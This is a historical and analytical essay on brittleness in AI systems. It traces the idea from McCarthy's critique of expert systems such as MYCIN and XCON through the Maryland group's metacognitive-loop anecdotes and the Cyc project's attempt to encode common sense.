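# Brittleness in AI systems and the search for machines that cope with the unexpected

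## What brittleness is, and what coping with the unexpected requires

An AI system is brittle if it fails when conditions differ slightly from those its designers planned for, usually without detecting the change. Researchers began using the word in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply the rules of human specialists to problems in one narrow field. They have since made much the same complaint about robots, software agents and models that learn from data. People seem far less brittle. Someone who finds a road closed can try another road, phone ahead or go home without any training in closed roads. It is still an open question whether a machine can improvise like this when its plan fails while still pursuing the plan's original goal.

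### The fence and the satellite

In *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005), Anderson and Perlis of the University of Maryland called brittleness arguably the most important problem in AI and illustrated it with two failures. In the Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles first held in 2004 by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, a vehicle kept trying to drive through a fence that its sensors could not detect. In the other case, controllers commanded a satellite to turn and look at an object away from Earth but forgot to include a command to turn back. Once the satellite had turned, it could no longer receive any orders, including an order to turn back.

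Both machines followed their instructions. On Anderson and Perlis's account, they lacked an expectation, meaning a stored description of how things should be going that the machine could compare with how things were going. The vehicle should have been moving forward and the satellite should have been receiving frequent messages from Earth, but neither was happening. Either machine could have detected that something was wrong by making this comparison, without any knowledge of fences or forgotten commands.

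The stories are worth checking because the Maryland group used them for years without citing a source and told them a little differently each time. *The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) added that someone had to shut the vehicle down before it burnt out its motors. *The Metacognitive Loop* (Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues, 2010) described a chain-link fence and spinning wheels.

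One vehicle in the official results nearly matches the story in the Maryland papers. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), Team Caltech's vehicle veered off course at mile 1.3 of 142, went through a fence, and could not get back through it to return to the road. Popular Science's *DARPA’s Debacle in the Desert* (2004) also describes the vehicle, a Chevy Tahoe, careening through a fence, and a spectator's page on the site Lemonodor describes it passing one barbed-wire fence and getting stuck at another. But the Maryland papers name no team, so the match is an inference. Team CIMAR's vehicle, which got tangled in wire within the first half mile, is another candidate. DARPA's list mentions neither an undetected fence nor overheating motors. The closest parallel to the motors is in *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem* (Nagle, 2004), a note written for another team. It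 quotes DARPA's account of the Red Team's vehicle, which got stuck on a bank of earth at mile 7.4 and the rubber on its front wheels caught fire. The published story may well combine accounts of two vehicles.

If the vehicle was Caltech's, the lesson changes slightly. It was heading back to its route when it got stuck, so it had a goal and was acting on it. It seems to have lacked a second way to reach the road once the direct way had failed.

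The satellite story is harder to trace. The 2005 paper reports that the craft was lost, but a 2008 article by the same group reports that it drifted back into contact. The 2006 version partly reconciles the two accounts. It calls the episode a loss but explains that mission control waited months for the orbit to bring the craft into a position where it could receive commands. So the controllers probably lost contact with the spacecraft only temporarily. No matching mission report has turned up.

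Some documented cases resemble it. NASA's *Million Mile Rescue* (2013) describes how the operators of SOHO, a spacecraft that observes the Sun, rewrote some command sequences in 1997 to spare its ageing gyroscopes. They left out a function that should have restarted one gyroscope whenever the craft entered its safe mode. The altered sequence first ran more than a year later, in a gyroscope calibration on 24 June 1998, and the operators then lost contact. The case of Voyager 2 is closer to the story, but it happened much too late to be the source. NASA's *Mission Update* (2023) reports that a series of planned commands on 21 July 2023 turned the probe's antenna two degrees away from Earth, leaving it unable to receive commands or send data. But Voyager 2 is programmed to reset its orientation several times a year. The next reset was due on 15 October, so NASA expected to regain contact even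 if every other attempt failed. A dish in Australia got a command through before then, and contact resumed on 4 August.

The two Maryland stories clearly illustrate how machines fail in this way, but they are poor evidence of how often such failures happen or of what spacecraft engineers ordinarily neglect.

### Narrow, and blind to it

The standard definition of brittleness comes from John McCarthy of Stanford University, who had argued since 1958 that programs need common sense, the everyday knowledge and reasoning that people share and seldom state. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) wrote that expert systems are "brittle" because they lack it, meaning that they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers originally contemplated and "usually don't recognize their own limitations".

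The narrow scope would do little harm by itself. Every tool has one, and if a program stopped at the limit of its competence and reported this, the user could look for an answer elsewhere. A narrow program becomes dangerous when it fails to detect that limit, because its output beyond the limit looks exactly like its output within it, so nobody has a reason to check. McCarthy's example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections. It rejected the name of a bacterium it had no entry for, which is merely annoying. But when told that a patient had cholera, it recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else, and the patient would probably have died before the two weeks were over.

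McCarthy also thought that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, provided that its user had some and understood the program's limits. A doctor would know that the diarrhoea needs treatment too. The program's brittleness mostly goes unnoticed when the user makes up for what it lacks. A vehicle alone in the desert has no such person to rely on, so the more autonomy a machine has, the more it matters that it can recognize its own limits.

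His first clause is about how much work it takes programmers to enlarge a system. Anderson and Perlis moved the emphasis to the system while it is running. For them, a brittle system is one that "fails utterly" when something unanticipated takes it even slightly outside its task specification. Later writing uses both senses, and a system can be brittle in one but not the other. A driving program might be easy to extend and still steer into a fence that nobody anticipated.

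### Perturbation, perturbation tolerance, anomaly

Anderson and Perlis define a perturbation as any change, in the world or in the system itself, that affects performance. Performance means any measurable aspect of the system's operation, such as whether it completes its tasks, how fast it reasons, whether its inferences are valid, or how much reward it collects on average. A new obstacle, a worn part and a sensor whose calibration has drifted are all perturbations. The problem with SOHO's gyroscopes was an internal perturbation, and the operators' remedy for it caused the next one.

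Perturbation tolerance is the ability to quickly regain the desired or expected level of performance after a perturbation. Anderson and colleagues present it as a generalisation of McCarthy's "elaboration tolerance", which measures how easily one can add or delete statements in a formal reasoning system. McCarthy's notion applies only to systems that reason with symbols, while theirs is meant to cover anything with measurable performance. The repairs they have in mind range from recalibrating a sensor to retraining a behaviour or changing the rules of inference.

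An anomaly is a deviation from expected values or outcomes. A perturbation is defined by its effect on performance, whereas an anomaly exists only relative to an expectation that the system holds. The fence was a perturbation for the vehicle whether or not anything on board registered it. It would have become an anomaly only if the software had contained an expectation such as "when the motors are driving, the position changes". McCarthy's second clause describes a perturbation that produces no anomaly. The system has left the conditions it can handle, but none of its internal comparisons finds a mismatch.

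A noisy sensor may also produce a reading far from the expected one when nothing important has changed. Anderson and colleagues consider such false alarms harmful, since a system that responds to one, say by discarding what it has learned and starting again, performs worse for a while than if it had done nothing. Adding expectations therefore helps make a system tolerant only if their violation usually indicates an important change.

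The definition of tolerance is limited because a system must survive a problem before it can recover quickly from it. A vehicle stopped by a fence has time to notice that it isn't moving and try something else, but a vehicle that notices this at the bottom of a ravine is too late. To avoid hazards like the ravine, a system needs some foresight about the world.

### Bugs, missing skills and brittleness

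Brittleness differs from both ordinary bugs and lack of skill. An ordinary bug is a departure from the design under the conditions the design was for. If an alarm clock set for seven rings at eight because of an arithmetic slip, correcting the slip fixes the bug completely. Lack of skill is the absence of an ability that nobody tried to build in, such as a dishwasher's inability to iron a shirt. A brittle system has the intended ability and works as designed, but fails in conditions the design did not account for. For example, a satellite navigation unit with no live traffic data can fail when workmen close a street. Its map and arithmetic are as the designers intended, and it is good at finding routes, but each time the driver turns away from the barrier, it directs the car back to the closed street.

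The boundary between brittleness and lack of skill depends on what the makers promised. In *Self-adjusting autonomous systems*, Cox and Perlis observed that nobody would expect Deep Blue to play even mediocre checkers, because IBM built it to play chess. But they added that AI aims at systems that work in a variety of situations, including unanticipated ones. A missing skill is harder to excuse in a machine sold as general-purpose, and a machine that proceeds as though it had the skill is brittle in McCarthy's full sense.

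The line between brittleness and bugs is more contentious. A sceptic could say that brittleness is only a name for bugs that nobody has found yet, since a rule for fences and an added command to turn back would have prevented both of the Maryland failures. Cox and Perlis replied that programming a specific reaction for each class of situation requires classes that cover every possible failure, and that the attempt had proved intractable. Anderson and colleagues went further, writing that relying on the designer's foresight had "repeatedly, and often spectacularly, failed". Their examples there were the fence and the satellite, which are thin support for so broad a claim, and Voyager 2's scheduled reset is a case where planning ahead worked.

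The stories do illustrate a better argument. The forgotten command was a human error, and the satellite was brittle because it had no way to survive it. Fixing that error protects the satellite against one omission, whereas building in an expectation of regular contact protects it against any omission or fault that results in silence. Similarly, a single check on forward progress detects a fence, soft sand or a dead motor. Voyager's reset works in the same way because it restores the antenna whatever turned it away. The main question is whether designers should plan for particular mishaps or for the few signs that many mishaps share, more than whether they can foresee things.

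### Muddling through and strategic perspective

Once a machine notices something unexpected, it has to respond. Haidarian and colleagues wrote that people "muddle through" unforeseen situations with simple general strategies, such as trying again, asking for help, checking the equipment, confirming the data, making small random changes, ignoring the problem, shutting down, starting some training and giving up. They were responding to a workshop announcement that had identified the amount of commonsense knowledge a machine would need as the bottleneck of the whole field. They argued that no store of knowledge would cover every surprise, and that a smallish set of all-purpose responses would deal with most of them. They thought both the vehicle and the satellite would have done better to make small random motions than to stay stuck.

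This approach is attractive because the machine does not have to find out what went wrong. Anderson and Perlis had pointed out that even a system that can tell only that something is wrong can ask for help, use trial and error, or turn to other work. The group built such responses into a cycle in which the system notes an anomaly, assesses it and guides a response into place.

Haidarian and colleagues anticipated an obvious objection: responses that apply across the board may just be general knowledge, in which case the problem remains. They replied that the list is short and that programmers can write it down as algorithms. That seems right about the list, but less so about choosing from it. The list includes both trying again and giving up, and which is sensible depends on the task's purpose, the time left and the consequences of another attempt. Random motions do little harm to a vehicle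 in the desert, but on a spacecraft they may use up fuel that nobody can replace.

A machine that copes with the unexpected needs strategic perspective as well as a stock of responses. This means that while improvising the next step, it keeps track of its overall aim, what it must not do in pursuing that aim, and how much time, money and wear the pursuit involves. Perturbation tolerance does not guarantee strategic perspective, because a system can regain its expected score on some measure after the measure has stopped reflecting what its users wanted.

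A machine can have one of the two abilities, muddling through and keeping perspective, without the other. Suppose someone sends a robot to collect a prescription before a patient's evening dose, and the pharmacy is shut. One robot tries the door again, asks a passer-by, takes a taxi to another branch, finds that shut too and carries on to the next town. It returns at midnight with the right medicine and a large taxi fare, having muddled through every obstacle but lost sight of the deadline and the expense. Another robot has perspective, because it holds a complete description of the errand, including the hour of the dose, the budget and the fact that a call to the doctor would serve just as well. But it cannot muddle through. Its program has no step for a closed door, so it stands outside until somebody fetches it.

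Spacecraft engineers have faced this difficulty in practice. Spaceflight Now's *NASA ‘hears’ from lost spacecraft after nearly two years* reports that NASA's twin STEREO probes each had a "command loss timer" that rebooted the flight computer after three days without a command from Earth. This is very nearly the expectation that Anderson and Perlis wanted for their satellite, combined with one of the simplest general responses. But the probes were due to pass behind the Sun and lose contact for three months, during which the timer would repeatedly reboot a healthy computer. Controllers tested this in advance by withholding commands. STEREO-A responded normally, but STEREO-B developed serious problems and lost contact for nearly two years. A machine can interpret three days of silence correctly only if it has information about the mission as a whole, specifically where the craft will be at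 the time, and a timer has no access to that information.

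## Expert systems and where they failed, 1956–1987

### Giving up generality

Expert systems were narrow by choice, whereas the first AI programs had aimed at generality. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, proved theorems in symbolic logic. The three followed it with the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they intended for any problem that could be stated as a starting state, a goal state, and a set of operators, meaning actions that turn one state into another. GPS compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference and looked up an operator that reduces differences of that kind. If it could not yet apply the operator, it worked first on the smaller goal of creating the conditions for it.

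Newell and Simon illustrated the method, which they called means-ends analysis, with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance, and a car reduces distance, but his car won't start. It needs a new battery, a repair shop has batteries, and he can reach the shop by telephone.

The father works round each obstacle while still trying to get to the school, which looks much like the improvisation that brittle systems lack. GPS could do this only with what a person had already written down. If the description of the problem left out neighbours, GPS could never find the option of borrowing a neighbour's car. It also had little to guide it when many operators looked relevant. With ten choices at each step, there are a million possible six-step plans. GPS solved puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves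 discs between pegs, but it never got far beyond problems about that size.

In 1965, Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford gave up generality and began working with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of organic molecules from mass spectrometer data. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules up and weighs the fragments. The same atoms can often combine in a huge number of ways, but DENDRAL contained chemists' rules about which fragments indicate which structures, so it could discard most of the candidates without examining them. Feigenbaum concluded that a program's power comes mainly from its specialist knowledge and much less from its method of reasoning, though DENDRAL's knowledge was no use outside chemistry.

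Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, described the typical expert system as sharply focused on a single task, usually with canned tactics in place of first principles. They added that such systems often contain no statement of the limits of their knowledge. The trade that Feigenbaum's group made didn't require this omission, since a programmer can give up generality and still record where the program's competence ends. MYCIN, the best-known system of the period, shows why programmers found this hard.

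### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

Edward Shortliffe developed MYCIN at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on blood infections and, later, meningitis. Its knowledge base consisted of if-then rules, such as this much-reprinted one, roughly paraphrased: if an organism is Gram-positive (it holds a certain laboratory stain), is round and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (strength 0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

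MYCIN worked through such rules backwards. It started from something it had to establish, such as the identity of an organism, and collected the rules whose conclusions bore on it. To apply the streptococcus rule, it needed the stain, the shape and the pattern of growth. If other rules could supply one of these facts, MYCIN turned to the conditions of those rules, and so on. When no rule could supply a fact, or when the fact was a laboratory result, it asked the doctor. This procedure, called backward chaining, kept the consultation focused, because every question was relevant to some hypothesis. It also meant that MYCIN never asked about a fact that no rule mentioned. The doctor could not easily volunteer such a fact either, because he or she typed only single words or standard phrases.

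The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how strongly a rule's conditions support its conclusion or, if negative, count against it. Specialists could rarely supply the probabilities that a full statistical treatment needed, but they could say that a finding was suggestive. If the conditions were uncertain, MYCIN multiplied the rule's certainty factor by that of its weakest condition, so a rule of strength 0.7 whose weakest condition stood at 0.8 contributed 0.56.

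Often two rules supported the same conclusion. If their contributions were a and b, both positive, MYCIN combined them as

a + b(1 − a).

The first rule gives a certainty of a, and the second adds a fraction b of the remaining 1 − a. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.4, the second rule adds 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, for a total of 0.82. Applying the rules in the opposite order gives the same total, because 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 is also 0.82. A third rule of strength 0.4 would raise the total to 0.892, and no number of further rules could raise it above 1.

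The formula combines evidence sensibly, but its only inputs are a and b. Suppose two patients have findings that satisfy the same two rules. The first has the infection that the rules describe, and the second has a disease that produces the same findings but was never entered in the knowledge base. MYCIN computes 0.82 for both. A low total would not indicate an unlisted disease either, because an ordinary case with missing laboratory results also scores low. To tell the two patients apart, the program would need an estimate of how often such findings come from something outside its rules, and the specialists who wrote the rules had no such figure. Replacing certainty factors with proper probabilities would not have solved this by itself, because a program that divides probability among a fixed list of diseases assigns all of it to those diseases, even when the right one is missing from the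 list.

With MYCIN, the doctor had to decide before the first question whether a case belonged to the program's field. The instructions at the start of the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from June 1978, include the sentence "It is understood that you have a patient who may have an infection."

### Ten cases of meningitis

MYCIN was very good within its field. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested how well it chose drugs for meningitis before anyone had identified the cause. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods chose ten difficult past cases from a county hospital, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed from the same written summaries. The treatment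 the hospital had actually given made a tenth set of prescriptions.

Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all hundred prescriptions without knowing who had written each one, or that one prescriber was a computer program. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. The first two ratings counted as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most evaluators | Cases where a treatable cause went uncovered |
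|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 55.5% on average (42.5–62.5%) | 3 to 5 of 10 each | 2 between them |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN's lead over the best specialists was slight, with 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 against 50 for the top faculty member. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers differed among themselves, not that the program beat the faculty. Yu and colleagues wrote that the specialists rated MYCIN higher than any human prescriber, although the hospital's doctors tied with it on the number of cases acceptable to most evaluators. The doctors used more drugs, prescribing two or three in eight of the cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN seems to have prescribed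 about as well as the specialists and more sparingly than the hospital's doctors.

Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases are few, though they also mentioned several hundred more in other tests. For assessing brittleness, the selection of the cases matters more than their number. All ten patients had meningitis, and people had established this before MYCIN received any data. People had also examined the patients and decided what to include in the summaries. The evaluation measured the quality of MYCIN's advice within its field and included no cases that tested it outside that field.

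Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's success partly to its thoroughness. Doctors can overlook a rare disease because it does not occur to them, while MYCIN retains every disease that someone has added to its knowledge base. The program has no such advantage with diseases that are missing from the knowledge base.

### What was missing in the cholera case

That test did not cover the case McCarthy tried, in which MYCIN prescribed only the antibiotic tetracycline for cholera. McCarthy assumed that the drug would kill the bacteria. The advice was sound as an answer to the question of which drug acts on this organism.

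McCarthy traced the failure to the program's ontology, the set of things about which it could hold information. MYCIN's ontology included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Patients were only partly included, because the program could not compare one patient's infection with another's. This would also have made it hard to modify MYCIN to learn from experience. The program represented bacteria as targets for drugs, but had no information about the fact that they can kill a patient or how quickly.

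In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy added that MYCIN had no representation of what happens after treatment begins. Its rules led directly from findings to a recommendation. A doctor could not ask it when a patient might go home or what harm a dose of penicillin might do. Cholera requires reasoning about two processes at once, because the patient loses fluid through damaged intestines while the antibiotic is still killing the bacteria. McCarthy considered finding a convenient formalism for such concurrent events a major unsolved problem for all of AI.

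McCarthy pointed out that the doctors who supplied the rules had thought about the effects of treatment, but they put only their conclusions into the program. This was reasonable for the infections they had in mind, because a suitable antibiotic usually works in time and the reasoning that connects the finding to the drug can be left out of the rule. In cholera, the drug alone does not work in time. Someone who understood why antibiotics were normally enough could see that cholera was different, but the rules contained none of that reasoning.

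McCarthy's one trial with a cholera case was enough to show that MYCIN had no general check on whether a patient's illness fell within its field. It is poor evidence of how often the program would have misled a working doctor, since it was a single test by a critic who published no transcript. One could also object that nobody would consult a program for blood infections and meningitis about cholera.

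MYCIN replied "unrecognized response" when given the name of a bacterium it had no entry for, which was a much weaker check of this kind. McCarthy's example was the organism behind Legionnaires' disease, which was not understood until after the program was finished. The reply revealed a gap in MYCIN's knowledge, but only if the doctor already knew the organism's name. A doctor who consulted MYCIN because they hadn't identified the organism would type in the findings and get the best match among the organisms on file.

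MYCIN never went into routine use. McCarthy asked experts in the area whether it would be appropriate to sell it to doctors. Some replied that someone would first have to keep its knowledge current, and others that it was unusable outside experiments because it couldn't detect when a case was beyond its limits.

### Half the rules every year

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, learned how much work it took to keep such knowledge current. Customers ordered its VAX computers by choosing from a long list of parts, and some orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, which created a bottleneck. Many attempts to automate the work had failed before John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote R1, which DEC called XCON.

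R1 took an order, added or replaced parts until the order was complete and consistent, and drew diagrams of where the 90 or so components should go. According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, DEC's manufacturing organisation used it regularly from January 1980. Its rules were good enough that it could usually recognise the right next step, whereas GPS would have had to search among alternatives.

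Polit's *R1 And Beyond* described the program from inside DEC. The version that arrived in 1980 had about 750 rules and could configure many orders, but DEC had to extend and refine it before it became dependable. The company formed a maintenance group. Most of its members were engineers without expertise in AI, and none knew the language in which McDermott's team had written the rules. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over, and by then the program had about 1,000 rules. It had 2,500 when Polit wrote. He thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. To avoid another difficult handover, DEC set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship for the people who would look after its systems.

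Judith Bachant and McDermott described the same period in *R1 Revisited: Four Years in the Trenches* (1984). Some of the new rules corrected mistakes or filled gaps in the original task. Others dealt with new products, or with jobs that DEC added once the program had proved useful. The growth was therefore partly a sign of success, but it did not level off as the original gaps closed. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported 6,200 rules after seven years. About half of them changed every year, which is about four times the number of rules in the whole program that DEC had received in 1980.

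Changing a rule in such a system is difficult because it can affect when other rules are used. The program repeatedly compares the conditions of its rules with the current state of the configuration, and when several rules match, it selects one. A new rule can therefore be selected where an old one used to be, and every later step may change as a result. Whoever adds the rule has to consider all the situations in which it might match, including those created by other people's rules. Soloway and colleagues found XCON's performance satisfactory but wrote that the program was becoming increasingly difficult to change. DEC was already writing XCON's successor in a new language, RIME, designed to make maintenance easier.

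XCON was still a good investment. The figures usually given for 1986 are 80,000 orders processed, 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and savings of about $25 million a year. Of the two parts of McCarthy's definition of brittleness, the first, being hard to extend, was XCON's main problem, and a large company could afford to pay people to keep extending it. The second, failing to recognise its own limits, probably mattered less than it did for MYCIN, because somebody had to assemble every machine and would find it hard to overlook parts that didn't fit together.

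McCarthy gave a more general explanation of why such upkeep never ends in his 1989 draft *Expert Systems and Mathematical Logic*. Whoever builds a formal model first decides which phenomena to include, and if a new one turns up, somebody has to change the model from outside. His example was meeting a herd of sheep on the road while cycling home across the Stanford campus, which had never happened to him and probably never would. He could still take another road, walk his bicycle through the herd or ask the shepherd when the road would be clear. A formal model of cycling at Stanford would leave out sheep, so a robot cyclist that relied on it would have to wait for a programmer to add them. XCON likewise had to be changed from outside to handle DEC's new products, although these arrived every few months and the company knew they were coming.

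### Technicians who rescued the program

An expert system's user may be able to recognise an unfamiliar case that the system cannot. In *Human Interaction with an "Intelligent" Machine* (1987), Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and David Woods examined this arrangement by observing technicians who used an expert system to find faults in an electromechanical device. As with MYCIN, the program directed the session. It chose each test or observation, the technician carried it out and entered the result, and at the end the program named the fault. For each problem, the researchers worked out the path the session should follow if everything went as the designers intended, and compared the technicians' sessions with it.

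Sessions often did not go as expected. An instruction might leave the technician to guess what to measure and under what conditions. The technician might misread an instrument or enter the wrong answer, or the device might be in a condition that the designers had not foreseen. The program could not detect any of these problems. It treated each answer as correct and continued, so it could end up asking questions that had nothing to do with the real fault.

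The technicians who recovered used knowledge that the program had not asked for. They understood how the device worked, so they could tell when a line of tests made no sense. They inferred what an instruction was meant to establish and ran a test that would establish it. When a session reached an impasse, they went back and looked for the answer that had sent it off course. Technicians who only followed instructions were more likely to stay on an unproductive path until it ended. The active technicians improvised but kept the goal of repairing the device in view, while the program worked through a sequence of questions.

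The study covered one program and one device, so it cannot show how common such breakdowns were in industry. But its criticism applies to a design that many expert systems shared. Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies*, had already argued that when the machine acts as consultant and controls the interaction, the person and the machine together may perform worse. The design gives the user the job of gathering data, but relies on that user's judgement whenever something goes wrong.

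### Can the user supply the common sense?

The obvious defence of expert systems is that the user's common sense can make up for the program's lack of it, and McCarthy allowed this defence for MYCIN. In the question session printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of his 1984 lecture, he said that the need for common sense is not a truism and that many useful programs do without it. An audience member proposed that a patient is safe if at least two of the program, the physician and the patient have common sense. McCarthy replied that the physician is supposed to supply it, and that it was "not clear" whether MYCIN needed it as well.

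His other example of a program that does without was the chess program, a much easier case. The rules of chess determine everything that can happen on the board, so a chess program never has to handle a new kind of piece. MYCIN, however, was safe only if a doctor noticed when a patient did not fit the program.

The defence works for cholera, since any physician would treat the diarrhoea too. McCarthy even suspected that the fear of misleading doctors came partly from programmers' habit of thinking their users are idiots. But the defence gets weaker as the mistake gets subtler. Yu and colleagues recommended MYCIN for practising physicians with limited experience of particular infectious diseases. These doctors would gain most from its advice, but they are also the least able to tell when a plausible recommendation rests on rules that don't fit the patient.

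The defence also assumes that users stay alert and keep their skills. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, questioned this assumption for industrial plants, where the classic approach automates the normal work and leaves the operator to handle abnormal conditions. Operators who seldom run the process by hand lose practice, and then have to take over when the process is hardest to control. Relying on users to make up for a brittle program may similarly weaken the skills they need to do so. The effect would be slight for a doctor who consults a program once a month, and much greater for a technician who follows one all day.

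McCarthy's concession applied only to programs like MYCIN. He told the same audience that many other kinds of program clearly need common sense to be useful at all. He argued in *Common Sense Knowledge* that a version of MYCIN extended into a robot physician would need the everyday physics that lets people expect, without solving any equations, that a dropped glass will break and the water will spill.

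## Lenat and Guha's diagnosis and the Cyc project, from 1984

McCarthy had argued that expert systems needed common sense, but he had no method for giving it to them. Douglas Lenat proposed that people write it down. In 1984 Lenat and Mary Shepherd started the Cyc project (the name comes from "encyclopedia") at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and Lenat worked on it until his death in 2023.

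Lenat came to the idea through two programs he wrote to make discoveries on their own. AM, his doctoral project of 1976, started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb for varying and combining them. It arrived at the prime numbers, among other things, but soon ran out of worthwhile things to try. Lenat could revive it for a while by adding rules. Its successor, Eurisko, could alter its own rules but faced similar limits. Lenat concluded that a program has to start with a great deal of knowledge to keep learning. He recalled in Wired's *CYC-O* (1994) that in about 1983 almost every branch of AI seemed to be running into the same obstacle, which he attributed to the lack of common sense.

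### Falling back on more general knowledge

*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) starts from McCarthy's definition of brittleness and adds a second bottleneck, the labour of entering knowledge into a program. Its diagnosis rests on what people do when their expertise runs out. They turn to increasingly general knowledge, though reluctantly, because it is less powerful. Some of this knowledge is factual, like the contents of an encyclopedia. Some is common sense that an encyclopedia's writers assume readers have, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. Knowledge of other subjects, however remote, may also help by supplying an analogy.

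An expert system has none of this to turn to. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) imagined someone describing a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body to a program that diagnoses skin diseases. The program might conclude that the car had measles. The program matches spots and ages to diseases but does not represent the fact that only living things fall ill, so it will diagnose whatever a user describes.

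Such a program looks cleverer than it is because its users supply the meaning of its words. Lenat and R. V. Guha, who had joined the project, developed this point in their 1990 book *Building Large Knowledge-Based Systems*. According to Davies (1999), they held that an expert system handles its subject at a single level of abstraction and cannot go deeper when it needs to. In an example from the 1985 paper, an expert enters a rule that if the doctor asks whether the patient has some symptom and the patient answers yes, the program should conclude that the patient has it. The rule seems sensible to anyone who knows about doctors and interviews, but the program treats its terms as arbitrary labels. It would work identically if it read "if the result of F083(A,B,C) was D, then conclude F002(B,C)".

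Lenat and Feigenbaum also tried to state how much knowledge a program needs. They called the minimum needed even to formulate a task the well-formedness threshold. The skin program, for example, knows too little to formulate the question of whether it is looking at a patient at all. Above the threshold, each added piece of knowledge helps more than the last, until the program performs like an ordinary practitioner. Many useful tasks are narrow enough for a program to reach that level with 50 to 1,000 rules. Beyond it, more knowledge mainly helps with rare cases.

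DENDRAL, a chemistry program that Feigenbaum had helped to write, gave strong evidence that specialist knowledge was valuable. The formula C20H43N allows 42,867,912 structures if the only constraint is how atoms can be joined in space. Chemical knowledge and rules for reading mass spectra reduced the number to about 1.07 million, and rules for reading data from a second instrument reduced it to one.

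Systems become brittle, however, when a problem falls outside their specialist knowledge. To address this, Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed the breadth hypothesis, which states that intelligent performance often requires a problem solver to fall back on increasingly general knowledge or draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. They gave the example of an engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit, who can use general electronics, handbook data on the components, or experience with the manufacturer's other products. If those fail, the engineer can compare electricity with water, which suggests looking for leaks, and finally try switching the circuit off and on or hitting it.

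The two acknowledged that they had less hard evidence for the breadth hypothesis than for their claim about specialist knowledge, and wrote that they would otherwise have called it a principle. Much of their case came from language. For example, a reader has to know the usual sizes of boxes and pens to understand "the box is in the pen" and "the ink is in the pen" correctly. This is good evidence that understanding ordinary text takes broad knowledge, but weaker evidence that a program with broad knowledge would cope with surprises. The engineer's last resorts need hardly any knowledge of the circuit, and the Maryland group later argued that such general strategies matter more than a large store of facts.

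### How a rule could acquire its exceptions

Cyc's first knowledge base consisted of frames. A frame is a record for one concept, with named slots that hold values. The first encyclopedia article that Lenat's group encoded was about coke, and its frame recorded that coke is a grey solid fuel, made mostly of carbon and used in smelting. Frames inherit values from more general frames, so the group moved each fact up to the most general frame for which it was true. The frame for irrigation began with a long description of how water reaches plants. Almost all of this was true of transporting anything, so the group left only a few particulars in the irrigation frame, such as pipes, ditches and pumps. The group could then add rain quickly, because raining is also a kind of transporting.

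Each kind of slot had its own frame, which could include a method for working out a missing value from other slots. The 1985 paper used this to show how Cyc might repair the interview rule, which is unreliable because patients lie, forget and mishear. In an ordinary expert system, somebody would discover each of these problems through a wrong diagnosis and add an exception by hand. With Cyc, the expert would first have to link every term in the rule to a concept already in the knowledge base. The expert would classify asking a question in an interview as a kind of querying, which is a kind of communicating and also involves remembering.

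The frame for communicating lists conditions for success: the listener can understand the speaker, and the speaker wants to convey the message. The one for remembering requires the memory to be accurate. Suppose that Cyc now needs the ways in which a medical interview can fail. It finds no such list, so it uses the definition of the missing slot, which is to collect the conditions for each step of the action and negate them. The result is six exceptions:

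- the patient didn't understand the question
- the doctor didn't really want to ask it
- the doctor misunderstood the reply
- the patient didn't want to give the true answer
- the patient misremembered
- the doctor misremembered what the answer signified

Nobody had entered any of these as a fact about medicine. Other general knowledge helps rank them. For example, doctors provide a service to patients, so the doctor is unlikely to be misleading the patient on purpose.

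This is a good reply to the view that programmers must anticipate every mishap. A single condition about wanting to tell the truth covers questions about drug use, family insanity and whatever people find embarrassing in ten years. It resembles the check on forward progress that the desert vehicle lacked. But the list of exceptions has no natural end. Lenat and colleagues noted that Cyc could keep generating less and less likely ones, such as a deaf patient whose silence the doctor takes for "I don't know". Cyc would therefore start using its first answer while it kept searching for better ones, and it would have to manage the computing time spent on the search.

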